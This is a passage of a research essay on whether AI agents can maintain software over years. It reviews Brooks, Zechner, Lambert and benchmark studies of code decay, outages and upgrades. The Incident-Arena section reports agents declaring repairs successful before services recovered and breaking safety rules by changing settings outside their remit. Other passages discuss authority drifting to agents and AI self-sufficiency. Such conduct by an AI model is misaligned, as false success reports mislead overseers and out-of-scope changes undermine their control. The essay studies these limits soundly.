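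Brooks also considered programs that would write software from a statement of the problem. These existed for sorting and for some differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and the solution methods are well known. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend the idea to ordinary software. Agents now write ordinary software from a few sentences, so he was wrong to treat this as practically impossible. But a few sentences leave much unspecified, and the agent decides the rest itself.

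Some of these decisions are small, such as choosing between a simpler design and slightly faster loading. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* points out that an informed developer often settles such questions while working, with some idea of which changes are coming. An agent usually lacks that background, and asking every time would slow the work down.

If a decision log records why the company's contractors are not on the payroll system, the next agent doesn't have to guess. But a log can contain only decisions that somebody has already made, and Brooks was mostly worried about questions that nobody had thought to ask. He recommended building prototypes for clients to try and then growing the program in small steps. With agents, this takes much less work, though somebody still has to try the prototypes.

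The client's wishes aren't completely fixed, either. Brooks recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s, companies refused to buy standard payroll programs because they considered their requirements too special. By the 1980s, custom programs had become so expensive compared with computers that companies were buying standard ones and changing their payroll procedures to suit them. If an agent chooses a reasonable design, its users may sometimes adapt to it.

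### How a series of successes could ruin a program

Recent critics have combined these older arguments into an account of how a program might decay even though each change to it succeeds. The fullest version comes from Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi. According to Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, an agent only ever has a local view of the code. It goes wrong roughly like this:

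1. The agent searches the repository for code related to its task. The larger the repository, the more it misses.
2. It writes a second version of something that already exists, or adds a special case. The tests pass and the change goes in.
3. Later agents find the new code and copy its pattern, as Codex did in OpenAI's repository.
4. The repository grows, so the next search misses even more.

The payroll program with its tax rate in forty places shows how fast this could become serious. If an agent has to find *k* places and finds each with probability *r*, it finds all of them with probability *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, assuming that the misses are independent. At 95% per place, it finds three places 86% of the time but all forty only 13% of the time. Duplication increases *k*, and a larger repository lowers *r*. Replacing the forty copies with one table brings *k* back to one, but no individual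 task requires the agent to do that, so it may never happen. (In practice misses are not independent, since one text search may find every copy, and a compiler or test may catch some of the rest.)

Zechner sees two differences between agents and human teams, which also write bad code. People eventually learn from a mistake, while an agent repeats it unless somebody notices and writes a rule. Rules work only for certain kinds of error. People also work slowly, so their mistakes accumulate gradually, and they usually clean up the code when it becomes too painful to work with. He says two people with agents can produce in weeks a mess that takes a large company years. By then they can't trust the tests either, because agents wrote those too.

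Zechner admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and it comes mostly from people he knows. Code also doesn't necessarily decay just because each agent sees only part of it. OpenAI's team had agents clean up the code and study the session logs, so a person does not have to notice every mistake. Zechner would reply that those agents have the same partial view as the ones that made the mess. Only measurements can show whether clean-up keeps pace with decay.

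The developer Changkun Ou has built a system that would be well suited to testing for such decay. *The Dynamics of AI Self-Development System Collapse* (Ou, 2026) describes how one agent scans the repository for bugs, technical debt and possible new features. The system then works on the most important tasks, three or four at a time, and commits changes that pass its tests and quality checks. In principle, it can run without people. Ou thinks the product could end up with every feature its competitors have, but he thinks it more likely to collapse into code full of bugs that the AI can't find, because no one would be correcting the project's direction as people normally do. This is conjecture, since he doesn't report having left the system to run alone.

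### Self-improvement that loses something

The same doubts arise about AI systems that improve the models they run on. In March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave one of the best sceptical accounts in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects. He agrees that self-improvement is real and that models are becoming central to building new ones. But a runaway process would require a closed loop in which each improvement leads to a larger one and no friction builds up, and he expects friction to undermine that loop.

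Part of the friction is that agents can optimise only narrow targets. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better number doesn't always mean a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He also remembers that automated model design caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

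More agents don't solve this, because similar models tend to propose similar ideas and people have to supervise them. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* workers, the job goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

times as fast. With *f* at 90%, ten agents make it about five times as fast, but ten thousand can't quite make it ten times as fast. A researcher can find work for three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. People also decide who gets the computing power, and companies are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to an experiment that runs entirely by itself.

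Lambert argues that each additional agent or unit of computing power brings a smaller return, so he expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He doesn't claim that the model gets worse with each round, though the title may suggest it. If every round of improvement brought nine-tenths of the previous round's gain, the total would keep rising but level off near ten times the first gain. A system that improves slowly, or stops improving, might still be able to repair its own software. His argument is therefore a good one against an intelligence explosion, but it has fairly little bearing on maintenance. It matters mainly to people who are relying on the next model to fix the current one's mistakes.

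### Getting from "not yet" to "never"

A commenter on an Interconnects essay asked Lambert whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The same question applies to every argument in this section. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* describes how often such limits have proved temporary. Researchers publish a supposedly impossible benchmark, every model fails it, and a few generations later the models score near 100%. A year earlier, its author had argued that if intelligence were enough, models would already be making new discoveries in mathematics and science. After recent results in mathematics, the author no longer gives that argument much weight.

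The essay discusses ProgramBench, a benchmark on which agents have to recreate complete programs such as the database SQLite. Arun Rao, a critic of fast timelines, had cited it because every model scored 0%. According to the essay, the best model got nearly all parts of most tasks right but finished none of them. Both readings are fair, but if Lambert is right about the last few percent, most of the difficulty could still lie ahead. Success on a run of earlier benchmarks also doesn't guarantee success on the next. The essay itself notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, mastered board games but then struggled with messier problems.

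An agent's forgetting between sessions looks like what Brooks called an accidental difficulty, one that comes from the tools. He gave the example of programmers who waited so long for a computer that they lost their grasp of the system they were working on, a problem that faster access to computers then reduced. Goedecke suggests that agents might overcome forgetting if their sessions were long enough for weeks of changes, or if they could modify their own weights.

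Software will always face unforeseen changes and clients who can't say what they want. But human programmers face these problems too, and they have still kept some programs working for decades. To conclude that AI systems can never maintain their own software, a critic would have to show that machines will always handle these problems worse than people do, and neither Parnas nor Brooks tried to show that. Rice's theorem limits what a program can determine about all programs, and Löb's theorem limits how systems can reason about their own proofs, but neither limit is specific to neural networks.

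The remaining view is that a network has no theories and only produces text that looks like the product of one. Goedecke has some sympathy for this as metaphysics but thinks it doesn't matter in practice if the agent tests its guesses and answers questions about the system correctly. Naur wrote that theories are inseparable from human beings, but he defined having one by what a person can do, explain and justify, and agents can attempt all of that. There is therefore no good argument at present for the "never" claim, though what agents' users report fits the "not yet" claim.

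Researchers could repeat Naur's compiler case with agents by giving them a large, well-documented system, asking for extensions, and having the original designers judge whether the proposals use the existing structure. If the share of good proposals rose with each new model, it would become hard to defend the claim that agents will never manage this. If the share stayed flat for several generations while the same models kept improving at isolated tasks, the critics would have identified an important limitation. Researchers could also test agents with lasting memory. If these agents damaged a program's structure as quickly as agents that start fresh, forgetting would not be the main problem.

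Another large program built in a few weeks would tell us much less. Willison reports that a swarm of agents wrote Amazon's official emulator of its cloud services, making 29,684 commits in the first three weeks. This is evidence that agents can build large systems, but three weeks is too short to learn anything about upkeep.

The rewrites of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may be more informative. In November 2026 Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, on several of them written in the programming language Rust. Curl's developers had fixed just over 200 bugs in a little more than three weeks. None of the rewrites had those fixes, and Stenberg asked whether they would keep up. Agents that merely copied each fix from curl would still rely on people to find the bugs. If a rewrite's agents found and fixed its bugs themselves, at curl's pace and for several years,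 that would be strong evidence against the critics. Abandoned rewrites would be weaker evidence for the critics, because people abandon software projects for many reasons.

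## The case that people and suppliers remain necessary

Even if agents learn to maintain code well for years, they may still depend on outside people and companies. For example, agents maintaining a rewrite of curl would depend on the people who fix curl if they only copied those fixes. Few people make the whole case in one place. Developers, researchers who test agents on running services, and writers on what AI would need to survive without human labour each make parts of it.

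Better models alone would not remove this dependence. An agent that never made a mistake in the payroll program would still have to learn that the company had changed its overtime policy, and its server would still need power.

### Where new requirements come from

Suppose agents run the payroll program perfectly, and then the company agrees with its staff to pay extra for night shifts. The program is now wrong, even though nobody has touched it and every test passes. The agents could not have predicted the change from the repository, because it came from a negotiation between people. Much of the change in Lehman's embedded programs starts this way, and each case again raises Brooks's question of what to build.

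Agents might learn what needs changing without a programmer telling them. They could read the staff newsletter, the tax authority's announcements and the complaints sent to the accounts department. They could also watch how people use the program. If forty employees a month look at their payslip, search the help page for "overtime" and then write to accounts, an agent could infer that the payslip explains overtime badly. It could try two new layouts and keep the one that leads to fewer messages. That would be perfective maintenance nobody had asked for, so even though requirements come from users, a person doesn't necessarily have to pass them on.

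Even so, part of the argument still holds. Usage data mostly record what people do with the program they already have, and contain little about people who gave up on it. The layout experiment also needed a measure of success, and a payslip that omitted the accounts department's address would score very well on the one used. People's wishes can also conflict. Staff may want to be paid on the 25th and the finance director may prefer the last day of the month. An agent can discover the disagreement and might propose a fairer date than either side would, but it can settle the question only if the company gives it the authority.

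Organisations have so far been reluctant to let agents set the rules for releasing software. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) reviews research prototypes and commercial products that use agents in the pipelines that build, test and release code. Agents wrote patches and reran tests, but no system in the review let them change the pipeline's rules, such as who must approve a release or how many errors trigger a rollback, without human approval. StrongDM's ban on human code review doesn't contradict this finding, because people made that rule. The review was not systematic and relied partly on vendors' documentation. Barnes and colleagues also warn that authority could shift to agents in small steps that each seem reasonable, so the present division of labour may not last.

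In *Towards Self-Driving Codebases*, Dan Robinson (2026) argues that "the important ideas are still coming from outside the software factory", meaning from people rather than agents. His examples are code completion in the editor Cursor, Descript's method of editing a recording by editing its transcript, and OpenRouter's single bill for models from many vendors. He also counts good architecture among these ideas, such as a data model that makes later features easy to build. He would leave much of the other work to agents. He thinks they could fix most bugs, because it is usually obvious what the program should have done. They could also run experiments on sign-up forms with real users to meet goals that people set.

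Robinson's three products predate the agents he writes about, so although they show that people have had valuable ideas, they don't show that agents can't. They also have more to do with winning customers than with upkeep. A payroll program can stay useful for decades without a feature that makes its company rich, as long as somebody updates the tax bands. Robinson's essay recommends that companies invest in better tooling for agents, and it was published on the blog of Detail, which sells developer tools.

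### Who maintains AI-written files

If people are necessary for upkeep, they should appear in the commit histories of files that agents wrote. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) checked this in 100 popular open-source repositories. They took 508 files that agents had added by July 2025 and 508 that people had added to the same repositories over the same period. They then collected all 3,238 later commits to those files through the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history.

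People made 83% of the commits to the AI-written files and 93% of those to the human-written ones. In their first month, the AI-written files received about half as many commits as the human-written files, which may mean they needed less attention, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. New features were the most common change to the AI-written files, at 22%, while bug fixes made up 12%. In the human-written files, bug fixes were the most common, at 17%. An automatic classifier with a precision of about 78% sorted the commits by type, so the smaller differences may mean little.

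Fewer changes could mean that the code was good, that nobody used the files, or that developers avoided them because they were hard to understand. Sawada and colleagues mention the last two possibilities, and could not control for how important each file was.

The finding that people made 83% of the changes to AI-written files is weak evidence that people are necessary, because the study recorded who did the work, not who could have done it. Coding agents were new to these projects, and maintainers who have always fixed the bugs themselves are likely to keep doing so. Agents made 17% of the changes to AI-written files but only 7% of the changes to neighboring human-written files. This difference looks a lot like habit, with people continuing to use agents where they already used them, although the AI-written files may also have been simpler.

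The counting method probably raised the human share too. A commit counted as an agent's only if it came from the agent's own account. If a developer had an agent write a fix and then committed it under her own name, it counted as human work. The researchers left out OpenAI's Codex because its commits don't carry its name. Repeating the study with the agents of late 2026 could easily give a different figure.

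### When a library, an interface or a security rule changes

Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote and continue to change. One of the real cases collected by Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, shows how a small change of this kind reaches a program. The project js-wacz used a library called glob to find files by name. It went roughly like this:

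1. Glob's developers published a new version, in which programs had to call the search function as `globSync` instead of `glob.sync`.
2. Dependabot, a bot that watches for new versions, opened a pull request that changed the version number from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3.
3. The old call no longer worked, so changing the number was not enough.
4. A person changed the call in the program, and in a test that used it as well, and the project merged the pull request.

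Other upgrades require more work. *DepRepair* (2026) lists renamed functions, moved imports, replaced interfaces and complete changes to how programs must use a library. A team can often put off these upgrades by keeping the old version, but that version may contain a security hole, and the new one may combine the fix with changes the team didn't want.

Teams have less choice about an interface to an outside service. If a bank replaces the file format in which a payroll program sends its payments, it will reject files in the old format after its deadline, even if the program passes its own tests. An agent could read the announcement and write the new export in an afternoon, but it would need access to the bank's test system to try the export out. If the bank also starts requiring a digital signature on every payment file, it may issue the certificate only to a company officer whose identity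 it has checked. The agent could then install the certificate, but the officer would have to obtain it.

There are now good measurements of how well AI agents upgrade libraries. Luo and colleagues started with 4,660 pull requests that bots had opened and people had finished. They kept 203 in which they could confirm that the new version broke the project and the developers' repair fixed it. Each agent was told to upgrade the library in the old repository within 60 minutes, and hidden tests checked the result. The best of ten combinations of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). All ten combinations failed on the same 65 upgrades. GPT-5.5 completed only 70 upgrades in Claude Code, so the scaffold made a large difference.

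In 36% of the failed attempts, the agent had changed some of the affected places and missed others. In 32% the adapted code ran but behaved wrongly, and in 29% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem. (An attempt could fall into several categories, and the language models that did the sorting agreed only moderately.)

In one failed upgrade, the new version of a client for the code-hosting service GitLab stored identifiers as 64-bit integers. Two agents adopted the new type in one part of the program and converted the numbers back to the old type in another. Both failed because the hidden tests required the new type throughout. But the client's migration guide allows this conversion, so the repairs may have been acceptable and the 49.3% figure may be slightly too low.

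Changes in behaviour are more dangerous, because the program often still compiles. For example, after an upgrade to the query engine in the database ArcadeDB, adding one to the largest number of a certain type began to produce an error. Agents may not write tests that would reveal such changes. In *BreakGuard* (2026), tests written by the older model GPT-4o detected 30% of breaking upgrades. They mostly caught missing functions and classes, and largely missed changes in behaviour. Spotify had the same trouble with an automated upgrade that passed its safety checks and then failed in use, according to a September 2026 report from the company cited by Luo and colleagues.

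The researchers deliberately selected upgrades that a bot could not finish alone, so these results don't mean that agents fail at half of all upgrades. GPT-5.5 is also no longer the strongest model. The researchers raised the best score by 15%, to about 115 tasks, by adding short instructions to consult the migration guide, update the affected code everywhere and test the result. Without them, the same model and scaffold had looked at the library's documentation in only 18 of 203 attempts. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from carelessness, which better models or scaffolds could well reduce. The agent still couldn't control when glob's developers or the bank make their next change.

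### Keeping a live service running

A program that people use over a network also needs somebody to keep it running, work that engineers call operations or site reliability. Even when the code is correct, a database can run out of connections or unsent messages can build up in a queue.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 faults of this kind in three working applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a chat service modelled on Slack. The agent had an hour to repair the service while simulated users kept using it. A repair passed only if the service recovered and stayed healthy. The researchers then restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held, and checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed settings outside its remit.

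The best model configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a success rate of about 64%. Over 3,000 trials with ten models, the agents typically took their first correct step within three and a half minutes, and in 55% of the trials they carried out every step of the reference solution. Yet 41% of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while duplicated records from the original fault were still causing trouble. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by continuing to adjust settings it had already corrected. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the success rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

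Agents did much worse when faults kept coming. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a service had around sixty faults within an hour, with up to eleven active at once. Nobody told the agent that anything was wrong. Every two minutes it received the list of alerts and had 110 seconds to act. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely for grouping alerts correctly and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and the one that reached 2.4% was a fixed-rule program with no language model.

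This was a very hard test. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it, and few real services have sixty faults in an hour. The models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also inexpensive ones. When the researchers injected only five faults, one agent handled 17% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, though the shorter runs differed in other ways. Tian and colleagues cite success rates of up to 78.5% for stronger agents on single faults that come with an explicit task.

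Neither test included human engineers, but Fu and colleagues cite a comparison on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. For now, a company that cares about its service has good reason to keep an engineer on call. But the gap would disappear if agents learned to wait for the queue to empty and then leave the settings alone, so it provides little support for the claim that people will always be necessary.

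### Earlier programmes: autonomic computing and BRASS

In the early 2000s, IBM concluded that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. It started a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and digestion without conscious effort. In a 2003 paper, IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described the goal as computer systems that manage themselves "given high-level objectives from administrators" (quoted in *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing*, 2018). These systems would configure, tune, repair and protect themselves.

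IBM began with performance tuning of its database DB2, according to *AI for Next Generation Computing* (2022). The usual design was a loop in which the system measured something, such as its response time, and compared it with a target. It then planned a change, such as giving one component more memory, made it and measured again.

Autonomic computing grew into a research field, and some of what it promised is now ordinary. Cloud platforms restart crashed programs and add servers when traffic rises. *Modern Computing* (2024) describes a range from full automation to partial automation with human oversight. But autonomic computing mainly automated the work of operators, not programmers. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022) contrasts it with systems that could evolve to handle unanticipated changes. An autonomic payroll system might have given itself more memory at the end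 of the month, but it couldn't have added a tax band. Today's agents can write the code for a new tax band, which is an advance on IBM's loop, but they still get their objectives from administrators.

The second, more ambitious programme was Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems, or BRASS, a four-year project announced in April 2015 by DARPA (2015), the research agency of the US military. It aimed to find out what software would need to keep working for more than a hundred years, because updating military systems took a great deal of time and money. DARPA's *Building Resource Adaptive Software Systems* describes tools that would work out what a program needs from its surroundings, detect when those surroundings change, and transform the program so that it does the same thing under the new conditions.

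If BRASS had succeeded, software could have kept itself working but not up to date, because the transformations had to preserve what the program did. A payroll program written in 2015 could have moved to each new generation of processors, but it would still have applied 2015 tax law. Four years was also too short to test whether software could last a hundred years, and BRASS has produced no widely known program that maintains itself in this way.

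### Hardware, electricity and payment

People can maintain a payroll program even though it runs on chips and electricity that others supply. Likewise, dependence on suppliers counts against AI systems only if "all of their own software" has to include everything that software runs on, or if the systems are supposed to operate without any people.

Software can't normally sign a contract or own a bank account, so a person or a company has to be the customer for the agents that maintain it. The bills can be small. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, an attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 on average and succeeded 59% of the time, or about $5.60 per successful repair. An agent could operate the account, and a profitable service could cover its own costs. Even so, a cancelled payment card might stop a self-maintaining program sooner than any inherited defect would.

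A company also buys the model, and the supplier or a government can withdraw it, as happened under export controls to the model that ported Bun. The company can protect itself by keeping a copy of a model whose weights are public, but it then needs its own processors and has to use that version until somebody trains a better one.

Processors and disks wear out. Software can cope with this for a while by moving work to machines that still run. If a share *d* of the machines fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is

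(1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

With a failure rate of 5% a year, half the machines would still be working after about thirteen and a half years. A system that needed only half of them could in principle last that long, although failure rates usually rise as equipment ages. Without the grid, a data centre would lose power far sooner, when its generators ran out of fuel.

To replace failed hardware without people, AI systems would have to automate a long chain of work. Robots would have to swap the parts, and factories without staff would have to make the parts and the robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep going and growing after every human had died. That includes running power plants, mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips. Keeping one payroll server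 running would take much less output, but probably not many fewer steps, since even a single modern chip needs a chip factory. The factories and mines run on software that the AI systems would also have to maintain.

Estimates of when this might happen differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible within five to ten years. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI would need, from self-repair and spare parts to energy supply, and suggests that complete independence could take more than a century. His figure deserves little weight, because he got the difficulty ratings behind it by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and other language models. The list is more useful, because it separates cases in which people help on site, help from a distance or don't help at all. A data centre could move from on-site to remote help long before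 anybody had automated a chip factory.

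## Whether faults build up faster than agents remove them

Everyone in this debate accepts that agents make mistakes. They disagree about whether later changes remove those mistakes about as fast as new ones arrive. If so, a payroll program could run for decades with a tolerable number of bugs, as many human-written programs do. If not, bugs accumulate, and agents start each year's work with a worse program than the year before.

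### A simple model of faults

Suppose each change adds *a* faults to a program on average and removes a share *r* of the faults already there. If the program contains *F* faults, the next change alters their number by

*a* − *rF*.

If each change adds an average of *a* faults and removes a fraction *r* of the existing ones, the number of faults, *F*, rises until *rF* equals *a*, and then levels off at *a*/*r*. For example, if three changes in ten add a fault and each change removes 1% of the existing ones, the program ends up with about 30.

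This assumes that an agent works as well on a bad program as on a good one, which is what Parnas and Zechner doubt. Suppose instead that each existing fault leads to *b* new ones per change, because later agents copy it or build on it. The number of faults then changes by

*a* + (*b* − *r*)*F*.

Faults still level off as long as *r* is larger than *b*, but at a higher number, *a*/(*r* − *b*). If *b* is larger, faults keep increasing, and they increase faster as they accumulate. Lehman's law of increasing complexity depends on a similar balance, and OpenAI's clean-up agents were in effect an attempt to raise *r*.

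Two programs that start without faults, with *a* and *r* as above, would contain about 24 and 39 faults after 100 changes if *b* were 0.5% in the first and 1.5% in the second. A researcher who watched either program for a few dozen changes could therefore hardly tell which one it was. After 1,000 changes, the first would contain about 60 faults and the second about 8,700, although people would have abandoned the second long before then.

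*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes a similar threshold for a single fault that spreads between linked changes. The fault dies out if each affected change passes it on to fewer than one other on average, and can keep spreading if the average is above one. The outcome depends partly on whether anybody detects the fault as it spreads. Detection matters in the simpler model too, because an agent must notice a fault before it can repair it.

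Nobody has measured *a*, *b* and *r* for a program that agents have maintained for years, but there is some evidence on each. For *a*, the hardest faults to deal with are those that no test catches at the time. The 11 models in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) completed 60.7% of tasks from 35 open-source projects, but dealt with only 14.8% of the defects that the task descriptions didn't mention and that maintainers found and fixed later. Code that passes today's tests therefore still leaves many defects for later changes to fix. This doesn't mean that agents add more faults than people do, because the original developers had presumably missed these defects too.

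### How the structure of agents' code changes

Poor structure is one way old mistakes could make new ones more likely. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracked code structure over 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent received a description of new behaviour and extended the code it had written so far. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and ends with one that searches files in six languages. The agent isn't told in advance about the other languages, so if it ties its code closely to Python at the start, it has to undo this later.

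GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. A checkpoint counted only if the code passed every test for it and for all the earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake could make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5's code passed the tests of core behaviour, which the descriptions stated or showed explicitly, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. A function is a named piece of code that other code can call. Its cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, and each "if" usually adds one. They gave every function a mass,

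mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and defined erosion as the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose the payroll program has one large function that calculates pay, with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. An agent has to add eight rules about bonuses, and it could do this in two ways that might both pass the same tests. If it adds eight branches to the large function, that function grows to a complexity of 28 and 144 lines, and erosion rises to 63%. If it writes two new functions of 25 lines with four branches each, erosion falls to 44%.

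Agents mostly did the former. Erosion rose in 77% of their runs. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The program accepted seven options, and the model had written a separate pair of branches for each, all following the same pattern, instead of one routine for all seven.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the measure to 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, where it also rose about five times as fast from one measured version to the next. The comparison of growth rates is rough, because each new agent version substantially extended a young program, while the repository versions were randomly chosen commits that could have any amount of work between them. The repositories were also all still maintained,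 so the comparison leaves out human projects that had collapsed.

Better instructions helped at the start. A prompt that warned agents against oversized functions, heavy nesting and long chains of conditions lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the prompts. Only GPT-5.4's code improved during its runs with this prompt. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints with the prompt, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. No run included separate clean-up sessions like those OpenAI's team scheduled, so we can't tell whether such sessions would have stopped the decline.

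It is also unclear how much erosion matters. It barely correlated with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only weakly with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The program's line count predicted both better. There is therefore good evidence that the structure of agents' code deteriorates when nobody cleans it up, but not that this deterioration, as measured here, causes more faults later.

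*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the histories of real Python projects, also found that agents' code had a weaker structure than human code. On the problems they solved, 15 of the 20 models did better than the projects' own developers at surface conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on an index that takes complexity into account. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers, which may partly explain the weaker structure, since reorganising code takes extra lines.

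### Isolated tasks and continuous work

Giving agents the same tasks with and without their own earlier mistakes tests more directly whether those mistakes hurt their later work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with stretches of history from seven open-source projects, grouping the commits into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. In the isolated version, agents started every milestone from the project's real code at that point. In the continuous version, they worked through the milestones on their own code, so any mistake they didn't repair stayed in it.

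Agents scored over 80% on isolated milestones, but in continuous work the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% in isolation to 21% in continuous work. The tasks were the same, so most of the difference must come from working on code that the agent had already changed.

The score combines recall, the share of tests for new behaviour that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which is roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes 15 of the new tests and breaks none of the old ones scores 94%. If it also breaks 30 old tests, its score drops to 50%, even though 99.5% of the old tests still pass. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that most of the program has stopped working. Still, no agent in continuous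 work completed more than 13.4% of its milestones with every test passing, and most of the milestones completed that way came early.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) found a similar gap with newer models. It used 73 features from 53 open-source projects. Developers had built each feature in two to ten stages, and agents had to work through the same stages in order, building on their own code in one continuous session. After each stage, hidden tests checked both new and old behaviour, but the agent never learned the results.

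The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages, but only 49.3% of its features worked as a whole at the end. For all ten agents together, the figures were 62.7% and 28.5%. Testing only the latest change would have missed some failures. Of the 273 runs that passed their last stage, 69 failed the final test of the complete feature.

### The chance of an unbroken run

An agent's chances at each stage depended heavily on the stage before. In Wang and colleagues' pooled results, agents passed the tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a stage that had passed and 22.6% of the time after one that had failed. With a pass rate of 62.7% at the first stage, the chance that *n* stages in a row all pass is

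0.627 × 0.702<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

For Claude Opus 5.5, the same calculation starts at 83.6% and then uses 79.2% for each later stage, which is the model's pass rate at those stages when everything before had passed.

| Stages in a row | All ten agents | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 66% |
| 5 | 15% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 10% |

These numbers are only illustrative. The 70.2% and 22.6% are based only on tests of new behaviour, while a stage also fails if the agent breaks something old. The calculation also ignores differences between agents and between features. For two-stage features, its result is close to the 44.4% that actually worked as a whole. For features with five or more stages, it is far above the actual 1.5%. Longer features may be harder, and the final test covers the whole feature at once.

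A low pass rate after a failure may not be caused by that failure, because hard features and weak agents also produce several failures in a row. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. Agents that had passed the previous stage passed 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it. This rules out harder features as the main explanation. Every agent also showed the gap in its own results, so weaker agents can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also used language models to trace the causes of failures in later stages, and the models attributed 72.9% of these failures wholly or partly to defects from earlier stages. People checked 90 cases and agreed with the models on all of them.

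This is the best evidence for a substantial *b*, at least when later work builds directly on earlier work. It doesn't mean that everything eventually breaks. If the two conditional rates stayed constant, the share of stages that pass would settle at

0.226 / (0.226 + 0.298),

or about 43%. The agents did worse than that in practice: once a run had failed a stage, 85% of its remaining stages failed on average.

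Keeping a program working for years depends on repairing mistakes, because avoiding them all is unrealistic. Even if 99.9% of changes were right, the chance of a thousand correct changes in a row would be only 37%. Human programmers make mistakes too, and their programs keep working because somebody finds and repairs the mistakes.

### Regressions and inherited defects

Deng and colleagues blame regressions for most of the problems. In their continuous runs, agents kept implementing new behaviour at a nearly steady rate while damage to old behaviour accumulated. Wang and colleagues found that regressions were uncommon, and they blame inherited defects instead. Among runs whose feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had broken something that worked before. Among runs that had passed the tests of new behaviour at every stage, 7.3% had lost some of that behaviour by the end.

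Part of the difference arises because the low rates in FeatureArc cover only runs in which the new behaviour worked. Across all runs, 5.5% to 20.5% broke old behaviour, depending on the agent. The tasks also differed. A milestone in SWE-Milestone touched 27 files on average, and agents worked through between 9 and 23 milestones in one project. Many milestones were independent of each other, so an agent could add a new export format while an unrelated search function stayed broken. In FeatureArc, each stage extended the same feature, so a defect in it was likely to interfere with the next stage.

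The terms "regression" and "inherited defect" also overlap. If an agent breaks the pension calculation in March and doesn't notice, the fault is a regression in March and an inherited defect in April. Deng and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's errors across milestones and found that a growing share were inherited from earlier milestones. Their count of broken tests may also include some behaviour that the agent never got right. They define old tests as those that pass at the start of a milestone. If this means passing on the project's real code rather than the agent's version, a feature that the agent got wrong earlier would count as broken at every later milestone.

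Whether the pension calculation once worked makes little difference to a user. Either way, agents added mistakes at a moderate rate and removed very few of them.

### Feedback that the benchmarks withhold

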